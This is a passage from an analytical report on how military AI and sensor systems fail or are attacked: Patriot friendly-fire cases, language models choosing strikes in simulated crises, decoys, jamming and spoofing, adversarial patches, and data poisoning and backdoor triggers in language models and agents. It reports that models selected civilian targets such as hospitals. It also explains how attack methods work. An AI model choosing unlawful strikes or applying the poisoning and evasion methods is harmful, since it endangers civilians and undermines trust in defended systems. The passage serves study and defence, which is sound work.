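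Both judgements are reasonable, because they are based on different totals. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But Hawley (2017) points out in *Patriot Wars* that the system made only eleven engagements, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. As with the drone watching mostly civilian roads, a tiny error rate per sortie became a large share of the attacks because there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles.

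An over-broad rule tends to fail in the same way each time, so investigators can trace the failure and programmers can narrow the rule. An opponent can also exploit this regularity. If it learns which flight path makes a battery fire, it can fly a cheap drone along that path and make the defenders use an expensive interceptor.

### Missing and outdated data

The Patriot crew also lacked information that might have saved the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted IFF mode and a simpler unencrypted one, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The British board thought the lack of a direct link had probably made it harder to get the codes. It also thought the crew would have been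 more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

The most likely fault in the aircraft was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for a broken IFF. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the flight. The software treated the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a missile, although a power failure also prevents a reply. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to report every type of failure.

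Outdated records can make a system fail even when everything else works correctly. The Decoder links ageing American target databases to the strike on the school in Minab. A weapon guided by an old record can hit the building that the planners chose, and the software may report a success. The error becomes visible only when someone compares the record with a newer source. Some targeting experts hope to automate this comparison, for example by checking targets against Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. An opponent who realises that the other side's target list is old can move its headquarters and let the attacker waste weapons on the former site.

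### Crews who cannot correct the system

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

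After that accident, American commanders wanted a second check before each launch. But on 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of the incident. A U.S. battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile. The reports reinforced each other, and the command centre ordered two launches.

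Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led a review after the war, describes a different chain of events. Commanders had put the launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor found no missile at the predicted location, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

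In the first account, people ordered an attack on a jet they mistook for a missile, while in the second, an order to prepare led to a launch at a phantom missile. Public evidence does not settle which is right, and the Defense Science Board wrote that data on the Patriot accidents were often too poor to establish exact causes. But Central Command's account did not explain how the crews mistook a jet for a much faster missile. Phantom missiles were also a known problem in that war. A CBS report in the AI Incident Database describes operators who wondered whether what they saw was real.

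On either account, the second look gave little protection. Several reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent, and two batteries with similar radars and software may misread the same signal in the same way. Putting launchers on standby delayed firing, but it also meant that an ordinary order to prepare had the effect of an order to attack.

Hawley thinks the Army adopted the automatic mode without considering where it came from. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. He had warned in 1992 against relying on it. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whatever formal authority the crew has. By 2017 the Army had added similar cases to its training, but he reported that such errors still occurred in tests when events did not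 go as planned.

Screens and controls can also mislead a crew. Lawfare attributes the 2017 USS John S. McCain accident, which killed ten sailors, to the destroyer's confusing navigation interface.

Decision-support systems can reduce human review to a formality. Kraus quotes an officer who described approving Maven's detections as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Repeated approval is not necessarily careless if nearly all the detections are right. Judging the officer's review would require knowing how many detections were wrong and what share of those the officer rejected.

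The dispute over Israel's Lavender system raises the same questions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among systems already in use, but being listed does not show how often it is wrong or how well people check its output. Like the analyst checking the drone's alerts, reviewers benefit from more time only if they have evidence that could expose a mistake, such as a recent photograph or a second source on the person's identity.

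Crews can also trust a system too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier trials of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, where at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Despite his criticism, Hawley defends using automation during a large missile attack, when operators who insist on handling each decision may be overwhelmed.

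Every Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times said that an operator always makes the final decision to strike. This is the companies' own description, and how much it protects civilians depends on what the operator can see. An opponent can exploit a crew's limits without deceiving the recognition model. It can jam the radio, which would leave a battery as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado, or send so many objects at once that nobody has time to examine them.

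### Language models choosing targets

Armed forces now use language models in planning, so researchers have begun to test what these models propose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, one model played all six countries in an air war of 14 turns. Each turn, it could choose up to three actions per country from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power plants, which may serve both civilians and an army. Another program summarised the results after each turn. Drinkall kept the countries anonymous and set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

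| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 |

Drinkall treats the strikes on civilian targets as apparent breaches of the principle of distinction. The strikes on dual-use targets fall in a legal grey zone because they may be lawful after an assessment of proportionality and precautions. LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than either of the other models to choose at least one civilian target in a run. The differences between models in dual-use strikes were small enough to be due to chance, and the region had little effect on how often the models chose civilian targets.

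The study also assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three historical attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall then averaged these values over all such strikes. A model that hits nine bridges and one hospital would score (9 × 5 + 210) / 10 = 25.5. Because a moderate average can hide one very harmful strike, the study also recorded the most harmful strike in each run. The average across all models rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

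If all six countries used all three actions on each of the 14 turns, a run would contain 252 choices. Picking at random from the menu would produce an average of 42 civilian strikes, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose fewer than four, so the models evidently avoided civilian targets most of the time. That is not very reassuring, because the law forbids every deliberate attack on a civilian hospital, no matter how many lawful choices a model also makes.

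The simulation does not estimate how often a real system would propose an unlawful strike. Drinkall concedes that offering a menu in which about half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that no humans played for comparison. The casualty figures are rough, and the situation had none of the uncertainty of a real war. No officer reviewed the choices. One model controlled every country, so it was responding to its own earlier aggression, which may explain part of the increase in the later turns. Armies may also adapt their models, and the developers have since released newer ones. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the risks would survive retraining, but did not test this.

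The results do support the narrower conclusions that a developer can't assume a general-purpose model will avoid civilian targets merely because it usually does, and that the choice of model can change the risk. The length of a test also matters. Other researchers have counted how often models refuse openly unlawful orders, but a model that passes such a test might still select a refugee camp in the twelfth turn of a worsening crisis.

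In a headquarters, this failure could appear as one unlawful option in a list of sensible ones, each with a fluent justification. A planner who asks the model once would not see how much its answers vary over thirty runs. An opponent could measure that variation, because Drinkall used publicly available models and adapted published code. An opponent that knows which model the other side uses can simulate a crisis many times and look for the moves that lead to the most reckless proposals. The results would be less useful if the army had retrained the model or removed civilian targets from its options.

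## Deceiving sensors with camouflage, decoys and false signals

An opponent can make a recognition system fail without tampering with its training data or software, by changing the light, heat or radio waves that reach its sensors. The opponent can do this by covering objects, moving them or adding new ones. Some methods cost almost nothing, such as cutting branches for cover. Others, such as printing a pattern that lowers the model's scores, require a computer and good knowledge of the model. So far the simpler methods have a much better record in war.

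### Hiding and unexpected behaviour

Camouflage reduces the differences a sensor can measure between an object and its background, so it has to suit the sensor. A net of green strips breaks up a tank's outline for a colour camera, but a thermal camera records heat and may still detect a tank with a warm engine through the same net. Camouflage works against people and software for much the same reasons.

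Unexpected behaviour can defeat software even when a person would notice at once that something was wrong. *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre, describes the best-known example. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days with a team of Marines training a robot to detect people, according to excerpts reported by Business Insider. Eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to reach and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another walked along behind fir branches. The robot detected none of the eight, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*.

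HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* explains that engineers had trained the robot's algorithm to detect people walking. The Marines deliberately caused a distribution shift by hiding in a moving cardboard box, which looked unlike the people in the training data. A human sentry who had never seen a moving box would still go and look at it, because boxes don't normally move, whereas the detector had only learned what walking people look like. Engineers could add pictures of boxes to the training data, but the next squad could use a different disguise.

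The story is an anecdote that someone called "Phil" told Scharre, with no published test report to support it. It doesn't include the robot's detection rate for people who walked up normally, so nobody can calculate how much the tricks lowered that rate. The Marines had also just spent six days with the system, an advantage that an enemy might lack. Even so, they needed only about a day to find its weakness, according to Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*. The tricks also have a military drawback, since a soldier who is somersaulting or sitting under a box moves slowly and can't easily shoot.

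### Decoys

A decoy gives the sensor a false target to find. This causes false alarms, rather than the missed detections that hiding causes, and draws weapons away from real targets.

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden replicas of HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher supplied by the United States. The replicas could look the same as real launchers on video from Russian drones, which sent the locations to ships in the Black Sea armed with Kalibr cruise missiles. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* reports that a senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post the replicas drew at least ten of these missiles in a few weeks. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) says this took only one week, and gives estimates of $1 million to $6.5 million for each missile. On those estimates, ten missiles would have cost Russia $10 million to $65 million.

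The count comes from one unnamed official whose side benefits from the story, but Russia's own claims offer some support for it. An American diplomat said that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent, while the Pentagon said that all 16 were still working, according to Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones*. Exaggeration for propaganda could also explain the Russian claims. If the Russian crews believed them, the decoys helped Ukraine in a second way, because an army that thinks it has destroyed a launcher may stop looking for it.

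Even a modest number of good replicas makes a missile less likely to hit a real target. If 16 real launchers stood among 48 replicas and the attacker could not tell real from fake, three out of four missiles would hit a replica on average.

Russia and Ukraine both use decoys. The Ukrainian military has reported inflatable and wooden Russian equipment, and in early 2024 Russian bloggers boasted that their troops had captured a very realistic mock-up of a Sentinel radar near Avdiivka, according to Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024).

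An opponent who watches for several days will notice a decoy battery that never moves and has no crew, so a convincing shape isn't always enough. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes how Ukrainian teams stay near their fake Patriot batteries, move the false radars and launchers, and tend to them after a strike as if they were real. The article credits these techniques with keeping Ukraine's Patriot units alive for more than three years. Decoys may well have helped, but a Patriot battery can also shoot down incoming missiles, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

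The accounts of the wooden launchers describe Russian crews who watched drone video, so they are evidence about people more than about recognition models. There is little reason to expect a model to do better with the same video, because a good replica has the shape and colours that the model learned from pictures of real launchers. More training on such pictures won't help, but a second type of sensor might, since wood gives off no engine heat and reflects radar differently from steel. The builders can respond by adding a heater and some sheet metal, which raises the decoy's price.

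Drones can also serve as decoys. Russia began planning unarmed decoy drones in late 2022 and producing them in 2024 at the factory that builds its Shahed attack drones, according to *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation carried by ABC News. If the defenders' sensors can't distinguish decoys from armed drones, they have to shoot at both or risk letting an armed drone through. At least one type of decoy carries a camera with a live feed, which shows Russia where the air defences are just before they destroy the decoy.

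### Jamming and false navigation signals

Many drones and missiles navigate by satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A jammer overpowers them with a stronger transmission on the same frequency. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if a jammer and a satellite transmit with the same power in the receiver's direction, the signal from a jammer 20 kilometres away, a thousand times closer than the satellite, is a million times stronger at the receiver.

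Spoofing replaces the true signals with false ones. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small timing errors produce large position errors. A transmitter that imitates several satellites with suitable delays can make the receiver calculate a position kilometres from the true one. Encryption makes military signals much harder to imitate, but it doesn't prevent jamming.

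Jamming a navigation receiver is easier for the victim to notice than feeding it false signals. A jammed receiver loses its signal, so the software can raise an alarm or switch to another method of navigation. A receiver that accepts false signals keeps reporting a position as usual, like a recognition model that gives a high score to a wrong answer.

Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that needs a person's approval for each attack must then abandon the attack or continue without approval, which gives its makers a reason to add software that can finish the attack alone. False navigation signals are a particular problem for such software, because an autonomous weapon whose position is wrong by three kilometres may search an area its user did not check beforehand. A drone can navigate without satellite signals by comparing its camera's view of the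 ground with stored pictures, but then its navigation also depends on image recognition, which has the same trouble over snow.

Jamming has affected far more weapons in Ukraine than deceptive patterns have. According to an AP analysis of Ukrainian military briefings in ABC News' *Operation False Target*, most Russian drones from the summer of 2024 crashed, were shot down or were sent off course by jamming. Fewer than 6 per cent of those launched from the end of July hit a discernible target. That figure can't show how effective jamming is by itself, because it also reflects gunfire and mechanical failure and may include unarmed decoys that were never meant to hit anything.

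### Patterns computed to lower a score

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a recognition model miss or misclassify an object. To find one, an algorithm keeps the model fixed and adjusts the pattern's colours until the model's score for "vehicle" falls. It repeats this over many pictures so that the pattern doesn't depend on a single view.

The resulting pattern usually looks like a meaningless jumble of colours. It can work because the model, unlike a person, recognises a car by combining many small numerical clues, and the pattern adds clues that count heavily against the object being a car.

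The algorithm can give each point of the pattern any colour on a computer, but a printer can't reproduce all of those colours accurately. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that their printer's versions were on average only a little over half as vivid as the colours requested. A physical patch must also fit on a flat part of the vehicle and be visible to the camera from the air.

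The last condition is the hardest to meet. Each pixel in a photograph records the average light from a small area of ground. If that area contains many tiny black and white squares, the pixel is grey, and no later processing can recover the squares. Shrestha and colleagues express the loss as

points of the pattern per pixel, in each direction = *R* × *g* / *s*

where *R* is the number of points along one side of the pattern, *s* is the length of that side in metres and *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Their pattern had 256 points along a side of 2 metres, and each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres. About seven points in each direction, or some fifty in all, therefore merged into each pixel. The computer had 65,536 points to work with, but the camera recorded the whole patch in about 36 by 36 pixels. At twice the altitude the same camera would record it in 18 by 18. A patch that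 relies on fine detail loses its effect as the camera climbs, so its designer has to use large blocks of colour, which leaves fewer patterns to choose from.

### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers disagree about whether printed patches work against overhead cameras. Woo and Lee (2026) conclude in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that patches can seriously weaken a detector in the real world. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found no frame of their desert footage in which a printed patch worked, and thought that earlier research might have overstated the threat. Shrestha and colleagues found very small effects on detectors in simulation and none in a small physical trial.

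The results printed in Woo and Lee's paper come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which the paper credits. All eleven scores and the video frame totals match, so the two papers together provide only one physical experiment.

| Physical trial | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
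| Target | Three real cars | One real Jeep | Two die-cast model vehicles |
| Camera height | About 40 and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m | Equivalent of 21 to 49 m |
| Pictures used to compute the patch | The same street and car park | Aerial and satellite pictures of other places | A simulated city |
| Result | Roof patch cut scores by 25 to 80% | No effect in any frame | No success in 21 pairs of photographs |

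Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, a common detector that gives each possible object an "objectness" score, which expresses how confident the model is that there is an object at that spot. For patches pasted into pictures by computer, they report the average objectness reduction rate. For one car this is

(score without patch − score with patch) / score without patch

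and the reported figure is the average over all the cars in the test pictures. A fall from 0.90 to 0.13 is a reduction of about 86 per cent. For printed patches, the objectness score ratio is the average score in frames with the patch divided by the average in frames without it, so a ratio of 0.25 means that the score fell to a quarter. A strong attack produces a high reduction rate but a low ratio.

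Shrestha and colleagues count an attack on a detector as a success only if the detector loses the vehicle. If a patch lowers the detector's score from 0.95 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.5, the attack fails by this measure, even though the score has dropped by 37 per cent. An opponent who wants to hide a tank cares about whether the detector loses it, but a lower score also leaves less margin before snow or dust pushes it below the threshold.

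*What the attacker knew.* Du and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the detector and hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where they later tested the patches. The roof patch lowered the scores in the street to between 0.197 and 0.343 of their normal level. Hartnett and colleagues also had full access to their models, but they computed the patches from pictures of other places. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the attacker had full access to one of four detectors, but the patch worked no better on that one than on the others, so access alone doesn't explain the results.

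The number of situations one patch has to cover seems to matter more. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on another kind of model, which labels every pixel of a picture instead of drawing a box around each object. When they computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 pictures, every patch succeeded. A single printable patch meant for all vehicles and views succeeded on 10 of the 24. Du and colleagues' patches, each made for one location, fall between these cases.

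Hartnett and colleagues suspect that their printed patches failed because of scale. One patch covered 160 by 160 pixels in satellite pictures with 30-centimetre pixels, equivalent to a square 48 metres wide, but they printed it only 1.2 metres wide. Shrinking a digital patch by only about 10 per cent eliminated its effect. The printed patches did cause false detections in close-up phone pictures, which suggests that the printing wasn't the main problem.

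The desert trial is good evidence that the patches it tested were fragile, but weaker evidence about what a determined army could do. Varying a patch's size while computing it is a standard way to make it less sensitive to distance, but the team didn't do this for most of its patches. It tried the method on one patch, without better results. The researchers also had a small budget and judged some of the results by eye.

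The attacks also weakened with height in the other studies. Du and colleagues' roof patch, tested on stationary cars in the sun, reduced the grey car's score to 0.251 of normal from 40 metres but only to 0.509 from 60 metres. For the white car, the ratios were 0.285 and 0.746. The camera, location and patch also differed between the two heights, so height may not be the only cause. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, where the height was known exactly, the success rate against one pixel-labelling model fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

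A sheet of paper on a car's roof hides part of the car whatever is printed on it, so a fair test compares the computed pattern with another pattern of the same size. Woo and Lee made this comparison digitally, and on their measure the computed patterns clearly did better. Computed strips around the car gave the best result, a reduction of 85.51 per cent, compared with 20.65 per cent for random strips. The computed roof patch achieved 72.59 per cent, compared with 29.06 per cent for a random one.

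The computed pattern made less difference to average precision, which combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. Average precision was 56 per cent without a patch, 20 per cent with a random roof patch and 6 per cent with the computed one. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the computed patterns, but the random patch alone caused 36 of the 50 points lost, which suggests that most of the fall in average precision came from covering the roof at all.

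Du and colleagues did not print a random patch for comparison, but random patterns reduced scores by 51 per cent in their digital test of the car park. The printed patch reduced the grey car's score there by 49 per cent and the white car's by 25 per cent, so computing the pattern may have contributed little to these two results. The blue car's score fell by 79 per cent. In the street, the printed roof patch reduced scores by 66 to 80 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for a digital random pattern. The street results are the best evidence that a printed patch can work when viewed from above.

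Shrestha and colleagues subtract the effect of an ordinary decal from that of a computed patch of the same size. The largest remaining effect on any detector was 2.6 percentage points; the detector lost 6.3 per cent of vehicles with the patch and 3.7 per cent with the decal. That patch used a generic set of colours, and with the colours that their printer could produce, the effect was at most 1.8 points on any detector. The pixel-labelling models were much more vulnerable, with an effect of up to 60 points on one of them, so an army can't assume that a result for one kind of recognition software applies to another.

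*The number of trials.* For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without the decal. Within the range of heights they had simulated, the detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs despite the decal. No successes in 21 attempts does not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^21. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

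*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

so a rate above 13.3 per cent is unlikely. The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 12.1 per cent. With that rate, 21 failures would still happen about 7 per cent of the time, so the trial cannot rule it out. The calculation also treats the photographs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be seven trials, and the limit would rise to about 35 per cent.

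Shrestha and colleagues say that their limit does not apply to full-size vehicles outdoors. They also left one success out of the calculation because they recorded it at a lower height than they had simulated. To rule out a success rate as low as 2.6 per cent, they would have needed about 114 independent failures in a row.

Together, the experiments show that a printed patch can lower a known detector's scores for a particular car in a known place, seen from about 40 metres. They do not show that one patch would hide a tank from an unfamiliar drone at an unpredictable height.

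Camouflage may work better when it covers more of the target. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses computed patterns that resemble ordinary military camouflage. A patch of this camouflage on a person reduced a detector's average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 compared with a random pattern in the same colours. When the pattern covered all the clothing of computer-generated people, the reduction was 0.32 to 0.43. Changing the colours removed most of the effect, so fading and mud might too. The researchers have not yet printed the patterns. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), by Fang, Gong and colleagues in a project with the US Army's research laboratory, edits photographs to repaint whole vehicles to match their surroundings. It reports a fall of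 more than 38 per cent in average precision.

### Patches compared with decoys and jammers

A patch is cheap to print, but designing one takes a lot of knowledge. The opponent needs a copy of the target model or a similar one, pictures taken from about the right height, and a way to test the result. The opponent might get the model from a captured drone, or guess that the makers adapted a public one and work from that. The military using the model can then retrain it, and the opponent may not know whether the patch still works.

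Someone building a wooden replica of a HIMARS launcher needs to know what the real one looks like from the air. The software the enemy uses to analyse the video, if any, makes little difference, and updating it is unlikely to make the replica useless. If a cruise missile hits the replica, the builder knows the deception worked. Wood and labour cost more than a poster, and a convincing site needs a crew to tend it, but the enemy pays for a missile each time the deception works.

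Jamming requires transmitters and knowledge of the enemy's frequencies, and it works whether or not the drone can recognise a tank. However, a jammer can also disrupt friendly drones and civilian aircraft, and its transmissions reveal its position. Jamming has no effect on a drone that needs neither a radio link nor satellite navigation. Recognition software is most important in such drones, and patches might be most useful against them.

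Hartnett and colleagues sensibly propose that an attack with a computed pattern is most interesting if it outperforms simple alternatives. Nobody has shown this for a vehicle seen from the air. A fair trial would test a patch, an ordinary camouflage net and a plain tarpaulin on the same vehicle, with the same drone flying over each. Until someone shows that computed patterns work better, an army with limited time has better reason to prepare for nets, wooden launchers and jammers.

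Patches still deserve some attention because their successes would be hard to notice. A patch that works produces no alert, whereas a decoy produces one that an analyst can examine. Decoys do add to the false alarms, which already make up much of the list of alerts when most vehicles are civilian. A person watching the video might immediately notice a garish square on a truck's roof, but armies buy recognition software because they have more video than people can watch.

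## Attacks on training data, models and language-model assistants

Besides using nets, wooden launchers and jammers, which leave the enemy's software unchanged, an opponent can tamper with the data a model learns from, steal the model, or plant text for a language-model assistant to read. Nearly all the evidence that these attacks work comes from experiments on civilian systems, and there is no confirmed public case of one being used against a military AI system in wartime. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim has good reason to keep an attack quiet and may never detect it.

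### Where an opponent can reach a system

The makers of a drone camera for finding armoured vehicles need pictures of enemy equipment, and usually have too few. They can download public collections, which anyone may have contributed to, or use captured footage and film from their own drones. The enemy has some influence over that film too, because it decides what stands in front of a camera over its territory. Developers of software that detects intruders on military networks face the same shortage. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) warns that developers who lack good labelled examples may turn to open data that already contain a hidden trigger.

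People then have to label the pictures, and many developers pay outside contractors to do it. An adversary could infiltrate these contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out the same risk for the data that developers use to refine language models.

Most developers take a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a huge general collection of data, and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a smaller set of their own. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, that military developers are adopting this practice because working without public data and pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Language models for planning are built the same way. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a model for drafting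 courses of action that the company Scale AI made by fine-tuning Meta's public Llama 3. Anyone who tampered with Llama 3 would reach every system built on it, though there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

The model runs inside ordinary software from many suppliers, and an opponent could try to break into any of them. Once the camera is in the field on drones, the enemy can shoot one down and recover its computer. Each update brings new footage and new software, which reopens the earlier routes of attack. If a decision-support system uses a language model, an opponent can also attack it through the documents it reads.

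| Attack | Access the opponent needs | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A way to add or relabel training examples | Odd examples in the data; sometimes worse test results |
| Hidden trigger | The training data or the model file | Normal test results; errors only when the trigger is present |
| Model theft | The file, a captured device or repeated use of the system | A break-in, a missing drone or an unusual number of queries |
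| Prompt injection | A document that the assistant will read | The planted text and, if someone keeps one, a log of the assistant's actions |

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model fails in the way the attacker wants. The crudest version is to label many tanks as buses, which makes the model worse at recognising tanks. Liezenga and colleagues expect thorough testing to expose a model that fails on a whole class.

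A hidden trigger, or backdoor, avoids this problem. The attacker adds a mark, such as a small square, to some of the training pictures and gives them the wrong label. Training reduces the model's error on these pictures too, so it learns to label a tank with a square on it as a bus, but it still recognises tanks without the square. Unlike an adversarial patch, a backdoor requires the attacker to interfere with the model's training.

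The main practical question is how much data an attacker needs to corrupt. Researchers used to express this as a share of the training data, which made large language models seem fairly safe, since even a small share of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion adjustable values, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack counted as successful if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

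The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required the same share of poisoned text in every model, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest.

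Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the trigger worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. For AI agents, which are language models that can act through other software, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a fairly sharp threshold. In one test, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, while 80 produced an agent that obeyed the trigger about 1 per cent of the time, and the rate rose quickly as more were added. The compromised agents did their normal work as well as clean ones.

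The trade site ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* overstates the experiment by Souly and colleagues when it says that an attacker need only post 250 documents online to compromise a language model of any size. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's filters. They also did not test whether the trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The effect of a different trigger, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and making a model recommend the wrong target only in certain circumstances might take many more examples.

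The only comparable test on military vehicles is less alarming. Liezenga and colleagues collected a small set of images of military and civilian vehicles and poisoned part of it with marked images. They could make a detector respond to the mark only by altering a substantial share of the images, which they doubt would be practical. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a large share of a small collection can still be a modest number of images. Nobody has run the test on a large military collection, partly because no such collection is public.

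The Dutch researchers also tried to detect the poisoned pictures. Existing methods did poorly, so they trained a small network to compress and redraw pieces of normal images. The network makes larger errors when it redraws a piece containing an artificial mark, and these errors reveal the mark. This method outperformed the others on the attack they studied, but it can only find marks that look unusual.

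Checking a finished model is harder, because the buyer may never see the training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this problem from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. The first looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal values. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare, but the traces become too faint in large ones. The second searches for an input that triggers the wrong behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it takes a lot of computing. Neither works well on large language models, where the trigger could be almost any phrase or even the subject of a conversation. Even if testers find a trigger, they cannot remove it and be sure that the model is clean.

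The IARPA teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, just as the tank detector may rely on mud. An opponent who discovers such a shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. Searching for saboteurs does not prevent this, because the model learned the shortcut without any sabotage.

### Stolen models

An enemy can steal a model by copying the file from a developer's network or from captured hardware. If it can use the system repeatedly, it can also record the answers and train another model to imitate them. Imitation works better against online services than against drones, because an enemy rarely gets to feed thousands of pictures into a working weapon. Theft may be unnecessary with a commercial language model, since the enemy can often rent or download the same model.

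Stealing a model doesn't change how the original performs, but it lets the thief test the model in private. With a copy of the drone camera's model, an army can photograph its own tanks under different nets, in different seasons and from different heights, and see which ones the model misses. It might learn the conditions in which the camera works reliably better than the owner knows them. However, a copy doesn't guarantee success, as Shrestha and colleagues found with their simulated patches.

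The owner of a model may have little evidence that it has been copied. Break-ins and unusual numbers of queries can show up in logs, but if a drone fails to return, the owner may not know where it crashed or whether an enemy recovered it. Encrypting the model makes it harder to copy from captured hardware. Retraining reduces the value of an old copy, but the new version may share many of its weaknesses if the developers started from the same pretrained model and pictures.

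### Instructions hidden in documents

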